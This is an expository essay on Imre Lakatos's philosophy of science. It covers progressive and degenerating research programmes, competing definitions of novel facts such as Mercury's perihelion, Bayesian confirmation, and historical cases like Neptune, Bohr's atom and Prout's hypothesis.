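Astronomers could have removed the conflict much more easily by saying that all planets except Uranus obey Newton's laws. This claim fits the observations perfectly but has less content than T₁, since it no longer predicts anything about Uranus. It is the equivalent of exception-barring in mathematics. Lakatos did not mind if astronomers temporarily listed Uranus as an exception, as long as they still treated it as a problem to solve.

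Another observation of the same kind does not count as a novel fact. If you have seen one white swan and propose that all swans are white, the next white swan is a limited success, but not a new fact in Lakatos's sense. Philosophers dispute whether a novel fact must be unknown beforehand or only unused in building the theory.

Lakatos was inconsistent about how often the third condition has to be met. In his definition, every new theory must lead to the discovery of a new fact. Some pages later he asked only that each step predict something new and that the predictions come true "every now and then". He needed the looser version because even Newton's programme went long stretches without a confirmed prediction.

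An imaginary case from Lakatos's lectures shows how much the looser version allows. A planet strays from its path, and a Newtonian proposes that a small unseen planet is pulling on it. Nobody finds the small planet, so he proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust hides it, and calculates where a satellite should detect the cloud. The satellite detects nothing, so he proposes that the theory behind its instruments is wrong. At each step he predicts something that others can check, so the series is theoretically progressive. Lakatos said that if one of these ideas finally succeeds, everyone will agree that it is outstanding science.

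Suppose that none of a programme's new predictions is ever confirmed. Astronomers would have been in this position with the supposed planet Vulcan if they had gone on inventing reasons why nobody could see it. Lakatos's conditions let us say that the programme has made no empirical progress so far, but they set no deadline after which to stop waiting for it. This is a serious gap for a scientist deciding whether to join a small programme that has made ambitious predictions but had none confirmed yet.

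### Progress with false theories

A programme can make progress even if every theory in it is refuted. Galle's discovery of Neptune confirmed T₂ and refuted T₁, which had only seven planets. Lakatos pointed out more generally that any success for the new content of one version counts against the version before it.

T₂ was false too. Le Verrier had assumed that the new planet was about 36 times as far from the sun as the Earth is, but Neptune is about 30 times as far. The orbit he calculated was wrong, though it gave the right direction for the planet in 1846. A false theory can imply many true things. Lakatos compared theories by their new, correct predictions, and by that standard one false theory can easily do better than another.

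Niels Bohr's theory of the atom was a harder case, because its assumptions contradicted one another. In his 1913 model of hydrogen, an electron circles a nucleus as a planet circles the sun. According to James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, a circling charge gives off light and loses energy, so the electron should fall into the nucleus almost at once. Bohr assumed that the electron can occupy only certain orbits and gives off light only when it jumps to a lower one. Yet he still used ordinary mechanics to calculate the orbits, so his theory depended on the old physics it contradicted.

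Bohr's model gave the known wavelengths of hydrogen's light. It also implied that some lines that spectroscopists had attributed to hydrogen really came from helium atoms that had lost one of their two electrons. Experimenters then found the lines in tubes of helium in which they could see no ordinary hydrogen lines. The English spectroscopist Alfred Fowler objected that, according to the model, a certain constant should be exactly 4 times as large for helium as for hydrogen, but the measured ratio was 4.0016.

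Bohr answered that he had treated the nucleus as fixed. If the nucleus and the electron both move around their common centre of gravity, the ratio becomes

4 × (1 + m/M₁) / (1 + m/M₂),

where m is the mass of the electron, M₁ that of the hydrogen nucleus and M₂ that of the helium nucleus. Since m/M₁ is about 1/1836 and m/M₂ about 1/7294, the result is 4.0016. This is the same correction that takes Newton's first model to his second. Fowler's objection became one of the theory's best pieces of evidence.

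Lakatos thought Bohr was right to carry on. He wrote that scientists may put an inconsistency into a temporary quarantine and continue with the positive heuristic. But he did not think that contradictions exist in nature, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that a science that gives up consistency gives up truth. So the programme must eventually remove the contradiction, as physicists did in 1925 when matrix mechanics replaced Bohr's theory. Bohr's successes came within months, which helped justify continuing in the meantime. Under Lakatos's conditions, a programme with contradictory foundations and no confirmed predictions would not have that justification.

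### Is the positive heuristic too vague?

The three conditions have a loophole. Suppose someone adds to Newton's theory the conjecture that a certain moth prefers violet light. The new theory explains everything the old one did and predicts something new about moths. If the moth does prefer violet light, the step meets all three conditions, although moths have nothing to do with gravitation. To exclude such cases, Lakatos required some continuity between the theories in a series, and the positive heuristic supplies it. Changes should follow from the programme's plan, as adding a planet to explain the path of Uranus did.

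But the plan is hard to pin down. Lakatos described it as a set of suggestions or hints, only partly spelled out. He summed up Newton's as the principle that planets are "essentially gravitating spinning-tops of roughly spherical shape", which would not have led Le Verrier to look for Neptune. He also allowed a degenerating programme to recover through what he called a creative shift in its positive heuristic, and gave Wolfgang Pauli's contribution to Bohr's programme as an example. If the hints are vague and scientists may replace them, it is easy to say after any successful change that it was in the spirit of the programme.

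In his 2025 chapter for Frigg and colleagues' volume, Jack Ritchie gives a more definite reading of the positive heuristic, seeing it largely as the building and improving of models. According to the editors' summary, the models are meant to turn empirical difficulties into mathematical ones, such as finding a model simple enough to solve or plausibly connecting a detailed model with a coarser one of the same thing. On this reading, steady improvement matters more to progress, and refutations less, than Lakatos's readers sometimes suppose.

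This fits Newton's seven models and Bohr's moving nucleus very well. It also lets us check whether a change replaces a simplification that the scientists already knew to be false. It would not exclude every convenient repair, and it is less clear how to apply it to programmes without mathematical models. Many ideas that began as minority positions in geology and medicine had no such models.

### Halley's comet and Marxism

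To contrast progress with degeneration, Lakatos liked to compare the use of Newton's theory to predict a comet's return with a theory of society. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to work out that the comet of 1682 moves in a long ellipse and was the same one seen in 1531 and 1607. He predicted that it would return around the end of 1758, and an observer saw it at Christmas that year, 16 years after Halley's death. Clairaut had improved the prediction by calculating how much Jupiter and Saturn would delay the comet. He expected it to pass closest to the sun in mid-April 1759, and was wrong by about a month.

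Without Newton, astronomers might have noticed that a bright comet appears about every 76 years, although they would have found it hard to tell that it was the same one. Neither Descartes's theory nor the old Earth-centred one could have predicted the date of its return as precisely as Newton's did. Lakatos valued the Newtonian prediction partly for that reason, since at first he counted a fact as novel only if neither rival programmes nor common opinion predicted it.

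Marxism was Lakatos's example of a degenerating programme. He judged that its bold predictions had all failed. Marxists had forecast that the working class would become poorer in absolute terms, but workers' living standards rose. They expected the first socialist revolution to happen in the most industrialised society, but it came in industrially backward Russia. They also predicted that socialist societies would have no revolutions and that socialist countries would have no conflicts of interest, but there were uprisings in Berlin in 1953 and Budapest in 1956, and the Soviet Union quarrelled with China. Marxists explained each failure (they used a theory of imperialism to explain the rising living standards, for example), but Lakatos said that these explanations were all "cooked up after the event". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Marxism as a programme that was at first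 theoretically progressive but empirically degenerating, and later degenerated in both respects.

Le Verrier also explained a failure afterwards, so doing that cannot be the whole fault. Astronomers had known about the trouble with Uranus for years, but from his explanation they also learned where to look for something new. Lakatos charges that the Marxists' explanations did nothing of the kind, and a defender of Marxism would have to find one that did.

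They might also dispute Lakatos's claim that Marxism had never successfully predicted a stunning novel fact. Marx's admirers credit him with foreseeing that industry would become concentrated in fewer, larger firms and that capitalist economies would keep having slumps. Whether the growth of large firms counts as a success for Marx depends on how surprising it was in his day and whether he had already built his theory around it. Lakatos wanted a test that Soviet Marxism would fail, which is a reason to check his examples carefully but not to think them wrong. He did not declare Marxism finished, since he held that any degenerating programme may recover.

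## Which predictions count as novel, and why should they persuade anyone?

Lakatos's verdicts on Newton and Marx both depend on which facts count as novel. Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, at first required novel facts to be "hitherto unexpected", so a fact was novel only if nobody knew it and no rival view gave people a reason to expect it.

Philosophers disagree about whether a theory gains more support from predicting a new fact than from explaining a known one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the Victorian philosophers William Whewell and John Stuart Mill. Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. Mill replied that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar", and found it strange that scientific thinkers should make much of them. The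 physicist Steven Weinberg, quoted in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence* (2021), gave the usual reason for siding with Whewell. People fear that a theorist may adjust the theory to fit facts she already knows, which would make the fit an unreliable test.

### Mercury's orbit

Lakatos's first definition of novelty excludes one of the most famous successes in physics. The point in Mercury's orbit closest to the sun shifts by more than 500 arcseconds a century because other planets pull on it (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Astronomers observed a further shift of 45 ± 5 arcseconds a century, which Newton's theory did not explain. On 18 November 1915, Einstein showed that his general theory of relativity adds 43 arcseconds a century. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) reports that he later told a colleague the result had given him heart palpitations.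 But Le Verrier had reported the anomaly in 1859, so Einstein had not predicted anything new to astronomers.

Lakatos wanted cases like this to count. He said in a footnote that "prediction" included "postdiction", the derivation of a fact already known, and he sometimes counted an old fact as novel if a programme explained it in a new way. Carrier, in *On Novel Facts* (1988), describes a resulting dilemma that he credits to Elie Zahar. The strict definition excludes Mercury's orbit, Newton's derivation of Kepler's laws and Bohr's explanation of the spectral lines of hydrogen, while the loose one admits almost anything, because any new theory redescribes familiar facts in its own terms.

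In 1973 Zahar proposed that a fact is novel if it was not part of the "problem-situation" that guided the theorist in constructing the hypothesis. A known fact can therefore count if the theorist was not trying to explain it. Zahar thought Mercury's orbit met this condition because Einstein had built general relativity for other reasons.

In the late 1980s, historians obtained about fifty pages of calculations, mostly from June 1913, in which Einstein and his friend Michele Besso tried to explain Mercury's orbit with an earlier version of general relativity. After they found a slip that had made their answer a hundred times too large, this version gave only 18 of the missing 43 arcseconds. Einstein kept quiet about the result and continued working on this version for two years, which Janssen and Renn consider perfectly rational. In a letter of 28 November 1915, however, he listed the result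 among his reasons for abandoning the earlier version.

Weinstein (2022), in *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence*, thinks that Einstein connected Mercury with the problem of whether his equations held in a rotating frame of reference. In 1913 he mistakenly calculated that they did, so he could hope that further terms would correct the figure of 18 arcseconds. In September 1915 he found that the equations did not hold, and told the astronomer Erwin Freundlich that his result for Mercury must suffer from the same fault. On this account, Mercury was not the only reason Einstein changed his equations, but it clearly belonged to the problem he was working on, so it seems not to count as novel under Zahar's wording.

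John Worrall, who had been a student of Lakatos, summed up the idea differently, by saying that "one can't use the same fact twice", first to build a theory and then to support it. This version is kinder to Einstein. His formula for the extra shift in each orbit, in radians, is

24π³a² / (T²c²(1 − e²)),

where a is half the length of Mercury's orbit, T the time the planet takes to go round, e a measure of how stretched the orbit is, and c the speed of light. The result is about 0.10 arcseconds. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, which makes 43. Astronomers and physicists had measured all four quantities without reference to the anomaly, and the formula has no other constant that Einstein could have adjusted to get the right answer.

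The old theory's failure to explain Mercury's orbit helped prompt Einstein to look for new equations, but he did not put the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century into them. A sceptic could reply that he might have rejected any equations that gave the wrong figure, which is also a way of using a fact. How much this matters depends on how many other equations he would have accepted.

### Does support depend on a scientist's biography?

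Alan Musgrave, another philosopher who had worked with Lakatos, objected in 1974 that Zahar had made the support for a theory depend on how its author arrived at it. If two physicists arrive at the same equations, one while trying to explain Mercury's orbit and the other while working on rotation, then on Zahar's account the orbit supports the second physicist's theory but not the first's. This is embarrassing for Lakatos's followers, since he had insisted that a theory's worth does not depend on what anyone thinks about it.

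Carrier adds that historians often cannot find out what a scientist was trying to explain. They disagree, for example, about how Antoine Lavoisier came to his theory that burning is combination with oxygen. Some think he began with the gain in weight when metals are heated in air, others with the gas that bubbles off heated compounds, and others with a general theory of gases. On Zahar's definition, the gain in weight supports the theory only if the first group is wrong. It seems unreasonable that chemists should have to settle this historical question before they can judge the evidence.

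Michael Gardner suggested in 1982 that a fact is novel if the theorist did not know it. This definition is easier to apply, but it still depends on the theorist's biography, and Carrier points out that it gives a theory more credit the less the theorist knows.

Worrall defined novelty without reference to any individual scientist. In 1978 he argued that it depends on the programme's heuristic, meaning its plan for building theories, and later he asked whether anyone would need the fact to construct the theory. His example is the wave theory of light, which does not imply any particular wavelength for the yellow light of sodium. Physicists pass that light through two slits, measure the pattern of bright and dark bands, and calculate the wavelength from it. The pattern then has to fit the theory, because they used it to fill in the missing number. It supports the claim about sodium only if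 there is other evidence that light is a wave. By contrast, the theory implies without any such adjustment that a small disc's shadow has a bright spot in the middle, so the spot supports the theory itself. It would do so even if Augustin Fresnel, who developed the theory, had seen the spot beforehand.

I think this reply deals with Musgrave's two physicists, because the same equations need the same facts whoever writes them down.

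It works less well where no one is adjusting a number. Carrier complains that it settles cases like the sodium wavelength but gives little guidance on the many known facts that were neither clearly predicted nor clearly accommodated by adjustment.

A fact can still support a hypothesis that was built from it. The philosopher Colin Howson, also a student of Lakatos, gave the example of an urn with an unknown proportion of black tickets. You draw a large number of tickets, putting each one back, and find that 30% are black, so you conclude that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black. You built this hypothesis entirely from the data, yet the data support it very well because you already had good reason to trust the sampling method.

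Musgrave preferred to call a fact novel for a theory if the best rival theory does not also imply it. On this definition Mercury's orbit is novel, since Newton's theory did not imply the extra 43 arcseconds. Henry Frankel and Richard Nunan, who both wrote about continental drift, later proposed variants that also depend on which facts a programme or its rivals have already used.

| Whose definition | A fact is novel for a theory if | Mercury's orbit, for general relativity |
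|---|---|---|
| Lakatos, at first | nobody knew or expected it | not novel |
| Zahar | the theorist was not trying to explain it | probably not novel |
| Gardner | the theorist did not know it | not novel |
| Worrall | nobody needs it to build the theory | novel |
| Musgrave | the best rival does not imply it | novel |

These definitions don't answer Whewell's question of why novelty should persuade anyone. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher, one person watches 99 tosses of a coin, records the results, and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another writes down all hundred results before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. Most of us would trust the second person more about the last toss. She probably has a reliable method, since the chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about one in 630 billion billion billion. Marc Lange changed the example so that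 the 99 results strictly alternate between tails and heads. We then trust both people about equally, because anyone can see the pattern.

The order of events therefore seems to matter mainly as a clue to whether a theory was adjusted to fit the facts. If you can see by examining the theory that it wasn't, it should matter little when the facts came in. If you can't, a successful forecast is good evidence that it wasn't. This suggests that forecasts should impress outsiders more than specialists, who are better able to examine the theory.

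### Starlight and Mercury after 1919

General relativity let historians check this, because it explained one known fact and predicted a new one. Einstein had predicted that light from a star passing the edge of the sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the figure British astronomers derived from Newton's theory. During the eclipse of May 1919, expeditions to Príncipe, off West Africa, and Sobral, in Brazil, photographed stars near the sun. According to *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (2014), the Príncipe plates gave 1.60 ± 0.31 arcseconds. The astronomers set aside one group of Sobral plates that seemed to support the smaller figure, because the sun's heat had affected the instrument. Later critics accused Eddington of favouring Einstein, but the historian Daniel Kennefick found no credible evidence of bias. *100 years of the first experimental test of General Relativity*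 (2019) reports that observers confirmed Einstein's figure at an eclipse in 1922 and at later ones.

In *Why was Relativity Accepted?*, the historian Brush (1999) found that physicists writing in technical journals and books mostly didn't give the bending of starlight more weight than Mercury's orbit, even though Einstein had predicted only the starlight result in advance. They should have if it matters that a prediction comes first. In the first two or three years after the eclipse, most physicists who commented in print treated the two as equally strong evidence. Over the next couple of decades, experts came to see Mercury's orbit as the stronger, partly because astronomers could measure it more accurately and partly because the calculation tested a deeper part of the theory. In the technical literature after 1923, Brush found one physicist, Richard Tolman, who said explicitly that the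 starlight was better evidence because Einstein had predicted it. He also cites one astronomer, Donald Menzel, who said so.

Brush also found a reason to give the light-bending forecast less weight, though physicists seldom stated it. Theorists had tried for decades to explain Mercury's orbit with Newton's theory and had failed, except by making implausible assumptions. Nobody had yet tried very hard to explain the bending of light in some other way, so another theory might still explain it. It took about ten years before Einstein's supporters could plausibly say that no other theory gave the right amount of bending.

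Brush admits that the comparison is not quite fair, since the two effects differ in more than their dates. Physicists also often call any consequence of a theory a "prediction", whether or not they knew it beforehand, so their remarks are hard to interpret. What physicists wrote in the 1920s does not settle what ought to have persuaded them. Still, the study is good evidence against Lakatos's first definition as a description of how physicists judged this theory. It is much weaker evidence against Worrall's version, which counts both facts as novel. Zahar's version looks irrelevant to how the theory spread, because Brush thinks only Einstein and Sommerfeld, who had received the letter of November 1915, knew that Mercury had influenced the equations.

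The eclipse that tested the forecast made Einstein famous, and Brush concludes that it forced physicists to take seriously a theory they might otherwise have ignored. Getting scientists to notice and pursue a minority view is a large gain, but acceptance requires more.

Brush argued that chemists gave extra credit to Dmitri Mendeleev's forecasts of undiscovered elements when they accepted the periodic table, but Worrall and the philosopher Eric Scerri dispute this. *State of the field*, a review of the debate, notes that scholars have repeatedly evaluated the main historical examples without agreeing on whether scientists treated novel predictions as special.

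### Probabilities instead of novelty

Bayesians try to do without a definition of novelty. They treat a person's confidence in a theory as a probability and change it by a rule named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes. If H is a theory and E a new result, then

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E).

Suppose specialists give a minority theory a probability of 0.05 and the consensus 0.95. The minority theory gives some result a probability of 0.9, and the consensus gives it only 0.1. When the result comes in, the probability of the minority theory becomes

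(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.14 ≈ 0.32.

A second result of the same kind raises the probability to about 0.81, and a third raises it to about 0.97. The odds started at 1 to 19, and each result multiplies them by 0.9/0.1 = 9. If each result also has a probability of 0.9 under the consensus, the odds don't change.

| Confirmed results | Starts at 0.05; consensus gives each result 0.1 | Starts at 0.05; consensus gives each result 0.9 | Starts at 0.001; consensus gives each result 0.1 |
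|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.42 |

The last column is for a more sceptical specialist. After three results she still slightly prefers the consensus, while her colleague has almost abandoned it. Neither has made a mistake. A fourth result would raise her probability for the rival idea to about 0.87, but no number of results would change the mind of someone who started at exactly zero.

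The example assumes that the three results are independent, given either theory. If the second and third only repeat the first, like more white swans, the probability should stay near 0.32. It also assumes that everyone trusts the results and agrees on the figures 0.9 and 0.1, but the two sides often disagree about exactly that. Finally, it assumes that there is no third theory. Brush (2010), in *Theory and Experiment in the Quantum-Relativity Revolution*, warns that when a prediction succeeds, we can't rule out that some other hypothesis might have produced it too. If so, that hypothesis would share the gain in probability.

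The figure of 0.1 for the consensus also needs care, because defenders of the consensus can often adjust their theory to fit the result afterwards. Suppose the consensus leaves one constant open, with ten equally likely values. One value gives the result a probability of 0.9 and the other nine give it 0.01. Before the result is known, the consensus gives it a probability of (0.9 + 9 × 0.01)/10, or about 0.1. Its defenders can later choose the value that works, but that version started with only a tenth of the consensus's probability. This kind of reasoning, which Howson used to explain why adjusted theories look weaker than theories that predict, does not depend on when the result was found.

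Mercury's orbit is a problem here too. If everyone already knows a result, its probability is 1, both overall and given any theory still under consideration, so by Bayes' rule it can't raise the probability of any of those theories. The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this problem of old evidence in 1980. Howson's solution was to ask what probability people would have given the result had they not known it. Hartmann (2024), in *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science*, finds this rather ad hoc, since it is unclear how far back in time one should go. He prefers to say that scientists learned that the new theory adequately explains the result, and perhaps also that its best competitor doesn't. This suits Mercury well, since astronomers already knew about the orbit in November 1915 and then learned that Einstein's theory explained it.

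### Lakatos and the Bayesians

Howson and Peter Urbach, both students of Lakatos, became leading Bayesians. As Frigg and colleagues report, they argued in their book *Scientific Reasoning* that Bayesian reasoning can justify the insights behind Lakatos's account. In Bayesian terms, a novel prediction persuades because the rival theory made it improbable, which is close to what Lakatos wrote in 1970. An ad hoc repair gains little support because it adds no new results and starts from a low probability. A scientist who is nearly certain of a hard core can reasonably blame a failed prediction on the protective belt, as astronomers did with Uranus.

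Lakatos would probably not have welcomed this Bayesian support. He regarded "probable truth" as a watered-down version of the old ideal of proof, and wrote that probabilism had long been a degenerating programme in the theory of knowledge. His main target was Rudolf Carnap, who had set out to measure how far evidence supports scientific theories but, according to Lakatos, ended up asking only whether a person's beliefs are consistent with one another. Lakatos also wanted a standard that does not depend on anyone's beliefs, and a Bayesian's starting probabilities are beliefs. Howson and Urbach can reply that enough evidence brings people's beliefs together, as it does for the two specialists in the table, but until then the specialists disagree and the theory gives no way to tell who is right.

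Hartmann applies Lakatos's test to Bayesianism in a chapter of Frigg and colleagues' 2025 volume. He accepts that Lakatos may have been right about Carnap, but argues that present-day Bayesianism is a progressive programme. He proposes that its hard core is the principle that people should change their beliefs no more than new information requires. Bayes' rule follows from this principle when the information is a simple statement of fact, so he moves the rule to the protective belt. Bayesians can then also deal with other kinds of information.

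Physicists sometimes argue that string theory, an attempt at a unified theory of physics that has little direct evidence, gains support because nobody has found an alternative despite much effort. Hartmann and two colleagues proved that this failure does raise the theory's probability under fairly weak conditions. The main conditions are that we are unsure how many alternatives exist, and that a larger number would make it less likely both that the theory is true and that the search fails. The proof does not show how much the probability rises. It also applies only if people have really looked for alternatives, so it does not support a consensus whose members discourage the search.

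Bayesianism can count as progressive only by a looser standard than the one Lakatos applied to physics. Hartmann grants that a philosophical programme cannot predict new facts, so he counts the new problems it can solve. He has good examples, but he leaves for another occasion the problem that matters most for scientific revolutions, which is what to do about a theory that nobody had thought of. In 1900 no physicist gave general relativity any probability. Some Bayesians would include it under "some other theory", but Hartmann finds this unsatisfactory because it leaves open what probability to give the new theory once someone proposes it. In the worked example, someone first had to choose 0.05 without help from Bayes' rule.

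## How does a minority programme overtake the consensus in Lakatos's account?

Lakatos wanted specialists to propose rival theories early. They can't weigh a rival against the consensus until somebody has proposed it. In his chapter for Lakatos and Musgrave's volume, he wrote that science has been a contest between programmes and ought to remain one. He regarded what Kuhn called normal science as just a programme that had won a monopoly, which he thought had happened rarely and never for long.

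### The stages of a takeover

Lakatos never listed the stages of a scientific revolution, but his papers of 1968 and 1970 imply this order:

1. A few scientists start a new programme while the old one still dominates. It faces anomalies from the beginning.
2. They develop it for a while without having to match everything the old programme has achieved.
3. The two programmes, which at first dealt mostly with different phenomena, come to imply conflicting things about the same ones.
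4. The new programme predicts novel facts, and experiments confirm some of them. Supporters of the old one can explain these facts only afterwards.
5. More scientists join the new programme, which by now also explains what the old one got right.
6. A few stay with the old programme and may still revive it.

The wave theory of light is a good example. In 1800 most physicists in Britain and France agreed with Newton's followers that light is a stream of particles. Lakatos used optics to illustrate the third stage, writing that Newton's first model dealt with refraction and Christiaan Huygens's wave model with interference, the bright and dark bands that appear where two beams overlap. He was wrong about Huygens, who used waves to explain refraction. Thomas Young, a London physician, was the first to use them to explain interference, in about 1801.

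Young claimed that the behaviour of light passing through two slits ruled out particles, but few physicists agreed. In 1808 Étienne Malus, who believed in particles, discovered that reflection can polarise light, which wave theorists could not then explain. Ten years later Augustin Fresnel entered a wave theory in a prize competition at the Paris Academy. Siméon Denis Poisson, a judge who favoured particles, worked out that Fresnel's theory implied a bright spot in the shadow of a small disc, and François Arago looked for it and found it. In 1821 Fresnel explained polarisation by proposing that the waves vibrate at right angles to the direction light travels.

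For each new effect, defenders of the particle theory of light had to suppose a new force or a new motion of the particles. Most physicists had accepted the wave theory by the 1830s, but David Brewster, who had made important discoveries about polarisation, never fully did. Einstein brought back particles of light in 1905, in a form that Newton's followers would hardly have recognised. This counts as a comeback only if we define the old programme very broadly.

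Lakatos noticed that new programmes often begin as what he called grafts on older ones that they contradict. Bohr's model of the atom, for example, relied on physics under which the atom should have collapsed. Lakatos thought two responses to a graft were unreasonable. Some physicists stop work until they have removed the contradiction, as Max Planck did when he spent about ten years trying to fit his own quantum constant into classical physics. Others decide that the contradiction doesn't matter. Lakatos preferred the approach of Newton, who kept developing his theory of gravitation while trying, without success, to reconcile it with the older view that bodies move only when others push them. As a grafted programme grows stronger, its supporters try to replace the old one altogether.

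Wave mechanics overtook Bohr's programme in this way. Bohr's programme implied that certain frequencies in the spectra of two-atom molecules are proportional to (m + 1)² − m², where m is a whole number. This gives 1, 3, 5 and so on, which did not fit the measurements. Bohr's followers replaced m² with m(m + 1), which gives 2, 4, 6 and so on, and fits. They had no other reason for the change, so Lakatos called it "sadly ad hoc". In wave mechanics, which began with Louis de Broglie's work of 1923–24, m(m + 1) follows from the theory. De Broglie had also predicted that electrons behave like waves, and in 1927 Clinton Davisson and Lester Germer found that a nickel crystal scattered electrons as it would scatter waves. Wave mechanics therefore met Lakatos's condition for eliminating a programme, which is that a rival must explain the programme's successes and then go further.

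### Protecting a young programme

A new programme may at first explain only facts that its rival already explains. By Lakatos's usual standard, none of these facts counts as novel, however good the programme's theories are. He therefore proposed judging the young programme as if its rival did not exist. If it would then count as progressive, scientists should keep it and shelter it "for a while" from the established one.

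His example was the kinetic theory of heat, which says that heat is the motion of molecules. According to Lakatos, it lagged for decades behind thermodynamics, which describes heat without saying what it consists of. This understates the kinetic theory's early record. In 1860 James Clerk Maxwell used it to predict that the viscosity of a gas does not depend on its density, which surprised him, and experiments confirmed the prediction. But around 1900 some prominent scientists still denied that atoms exist. In 1905 Einstein calculated how far molecular collisions should move a tiny grain suspended in water. A grain a thousandth of a millimetre wide should move about six times its width in a minute. Jean Perrin's measurements, from 1908, matched Einstein's calculations, and the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, one of the best-known sceptics, conceded that atoms were real.

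Lakatos did not say how long "a while" is. Paul Feyerabend objected that advice to wait rules nothing out if it has no time limit. But Lakatos defined rejecting a programme, in a footnote, as deciding to stop working on it, so he was asking only that some scientists keep working on kinetic theory.

### When is an experiment crucial?

Lakatos denied that a single experiment can settle a contest between programmes at the time, though scientists often describe revolutions that way. He called this "the end of instant rationality". The supporters of a losing programme may still find a new version that explains the awkward result and predicts something else. Experiments can often decide between two versions of the same programme, as the helium measurements did between Bohr's fixed nucleus and his moving one.

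In his 1968 paper Lakatos compared the competition between programmes to a war in which a programme can lose several battles and still recover. If its supporters try for a long time to recover and fail, scientists look back and call the experiment that defeated it crucial. Young's two-slit experiment was called crucial only after Fresnel's successes. Botanists and physicists had watched grains jiggling in water for most of a century before anyone used the motion to argue against opponents of atoms.

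The most famous case is Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's 1887 experiment to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. They split a beam of light, sent the halves along paths at right angles, and brought them together to make a pattern of bands. Turning the apparatus should have shifted the pattern by about 0.4 of a band, but any shift they saw was less than a twentieth of that.

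Few physicists in 1887 concluded that the Michelson-Morley experiment had ended the ether, though textbooks often present it that way. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through the ether shrink by just enough to hide the effect of their motion. Lakatos said the experiment appeared to defeat Maxwell's programme only after that programme had long been declining and Einstein's had long been progressing. By "Maxwell" he must have meant the ether, since Einstein kept Maxwell's equations.

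Hindsight can also protect a new consensus. In 1925 Dayton Miller told the American Physical Society, as its president, that he had overwhelming evidence of motion through the ether. His audience kept believing Einstein. The philosopher Michael Polanyi inferred that no objective standard explains what scientists accept. Lakatos replied that it was perfectly reasonable to set Miller's result aside, because Einstein's programme had been so successful. In 1955 a team led by Robert Shankland attributed Miller's result largely to temperature differences in his apparatus. But physicists in 1925 did not know this, and by the same argument they could have ignored a correct result.

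### Prout's hypothesis

Lakatos's best example of patience comes from chemistry. In 1815 the physician William Prout published an anonymous paper that compared the densities of gases with the weights of their atoms and claimed that atomic weights are whole multiples of hydrogen's. In 1816 he suggested that hydrogen might be the basic material of all the elements.

As Lakatos tells it, Prout knew that many measurements did not fit his hypothesis and blamed impure samples. Lakatos admits in a footnote that this is "rational reconstruction rather than actual history". The real Prout denied that there were any anomalies and put the atomic weight of chlorine at exactly 36. Other chemists soon got about 35.5, and Jöns Jacob Berzelius, the leading authority on atomic weights, strongly opposed Prout's hypothesis.

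The hypothesis nevertheless had able defenders for most of the century. In 1840 Jean-Baptiste Dumas and his student Jean Stas found that the accepted weight of carbon, about 12.2, was too high and that the true value was very close to 12. Chemists had corrected an accepted fact in the direction Prout's idea suggested, which is the kind of success Lakatos looked for. But the measured weight of chlorine stayed at 35.5. Jean Charles Galissard de Marignac, a Swiss chemist, suggested using half of hydrogen's weight as the unit, and Dumas later suggested a quarter. With a unit of 0.25, no weight is more than 0.125 from a permitted value, so the hypothesis predicts very little. Lakatos passed over this change, which looks like degeneration by his own standard.

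Stas began as a believer in the hypothesis, but after years of careful measurement he concluded in 1860 that it had no foundation. Marignac replied that Stas's experiments were exact, but that imperfect methods might still explain the differences. Maxwell sided with Stas. He argued that if there were two kinds of hydrogen molecule with different weights, physicists could separate them, and they had not managed to.

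In 1886 William Crookes, then president of the chemistry section of the British Association, suggested that some atomic weights are only averages. He was right, but his theories about how to sort the atoms were false, and he predicted nothing new that turned out to be true. Still, the defenders had some evidence. Many atomic weights are very close to whole numbers, and in 1901 the physicist Robert Strutt calculated that the odds against this happening by chance were about a thousand to one.

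The solution came from physicists and chemists studying radioactivity, who were not trying to rescue Prout's hypothesis. Frederick Soddy, who had worked with Rutherford, concluded by 1913 that atoms of one element can differ in weight while behaving identically in chemical reactions. He called such atoms isotopes. Francis Aston then used electric and magnetic fields to sort atoms by weight, and found chlorine atoms of weight 35 and 37 but none of 35.5. About 76% are the lighter kind, which gives an average of 0.76 × 35 + 0.24 × 37 = 35.48. Soddy compared the old measurements to finding the average weight of a collection of bottles, some full and some partly empty. Maxwell's argument about hydrogen also failed, because about one hydrogen atom in 6,400 is twice as heavy as the rest. Harold Urey and his colleagues found these heavier atoms in 1931.

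Prout was still only partly right. Nuclei contain neutrons as well as protons, which are hydrogen nuclei, and these particles lose a little mass when they bind together. An atom of chlorine-35 therefore weighs about 34.7 times as much as an ordinary hydrogen atom.

Lakatos concluded that there had never been a rational reason to eliminate Prout's programme. This is convincing if it means that Marignac and Crookes were entitled to keep working on it, but it does not show that most chemists were wrong to reject the hypothesis in 1890, when its defenders had no good explanation of chlorine. The case also fits the stages of a takeover poorly, since Prout's defenders did not make the decisive prediction. Lakatos admitted that they never thought of building powerful centrifuges to separate the elements.

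### Kuhn and Laudan on timing

Kuhn and Lakatos disagreed about why wave mechanics appeared when it did. Kuhn held that a crisis usually comes first, though he wrote in a 1969 postscript that a crisis need not be an absolute requirement. Lakatos thought it "mere coincidence" that de Broglie's work appeared while Bohr's programme was degenerating, and wondered what would have happened if de Broglie had published in 1914.

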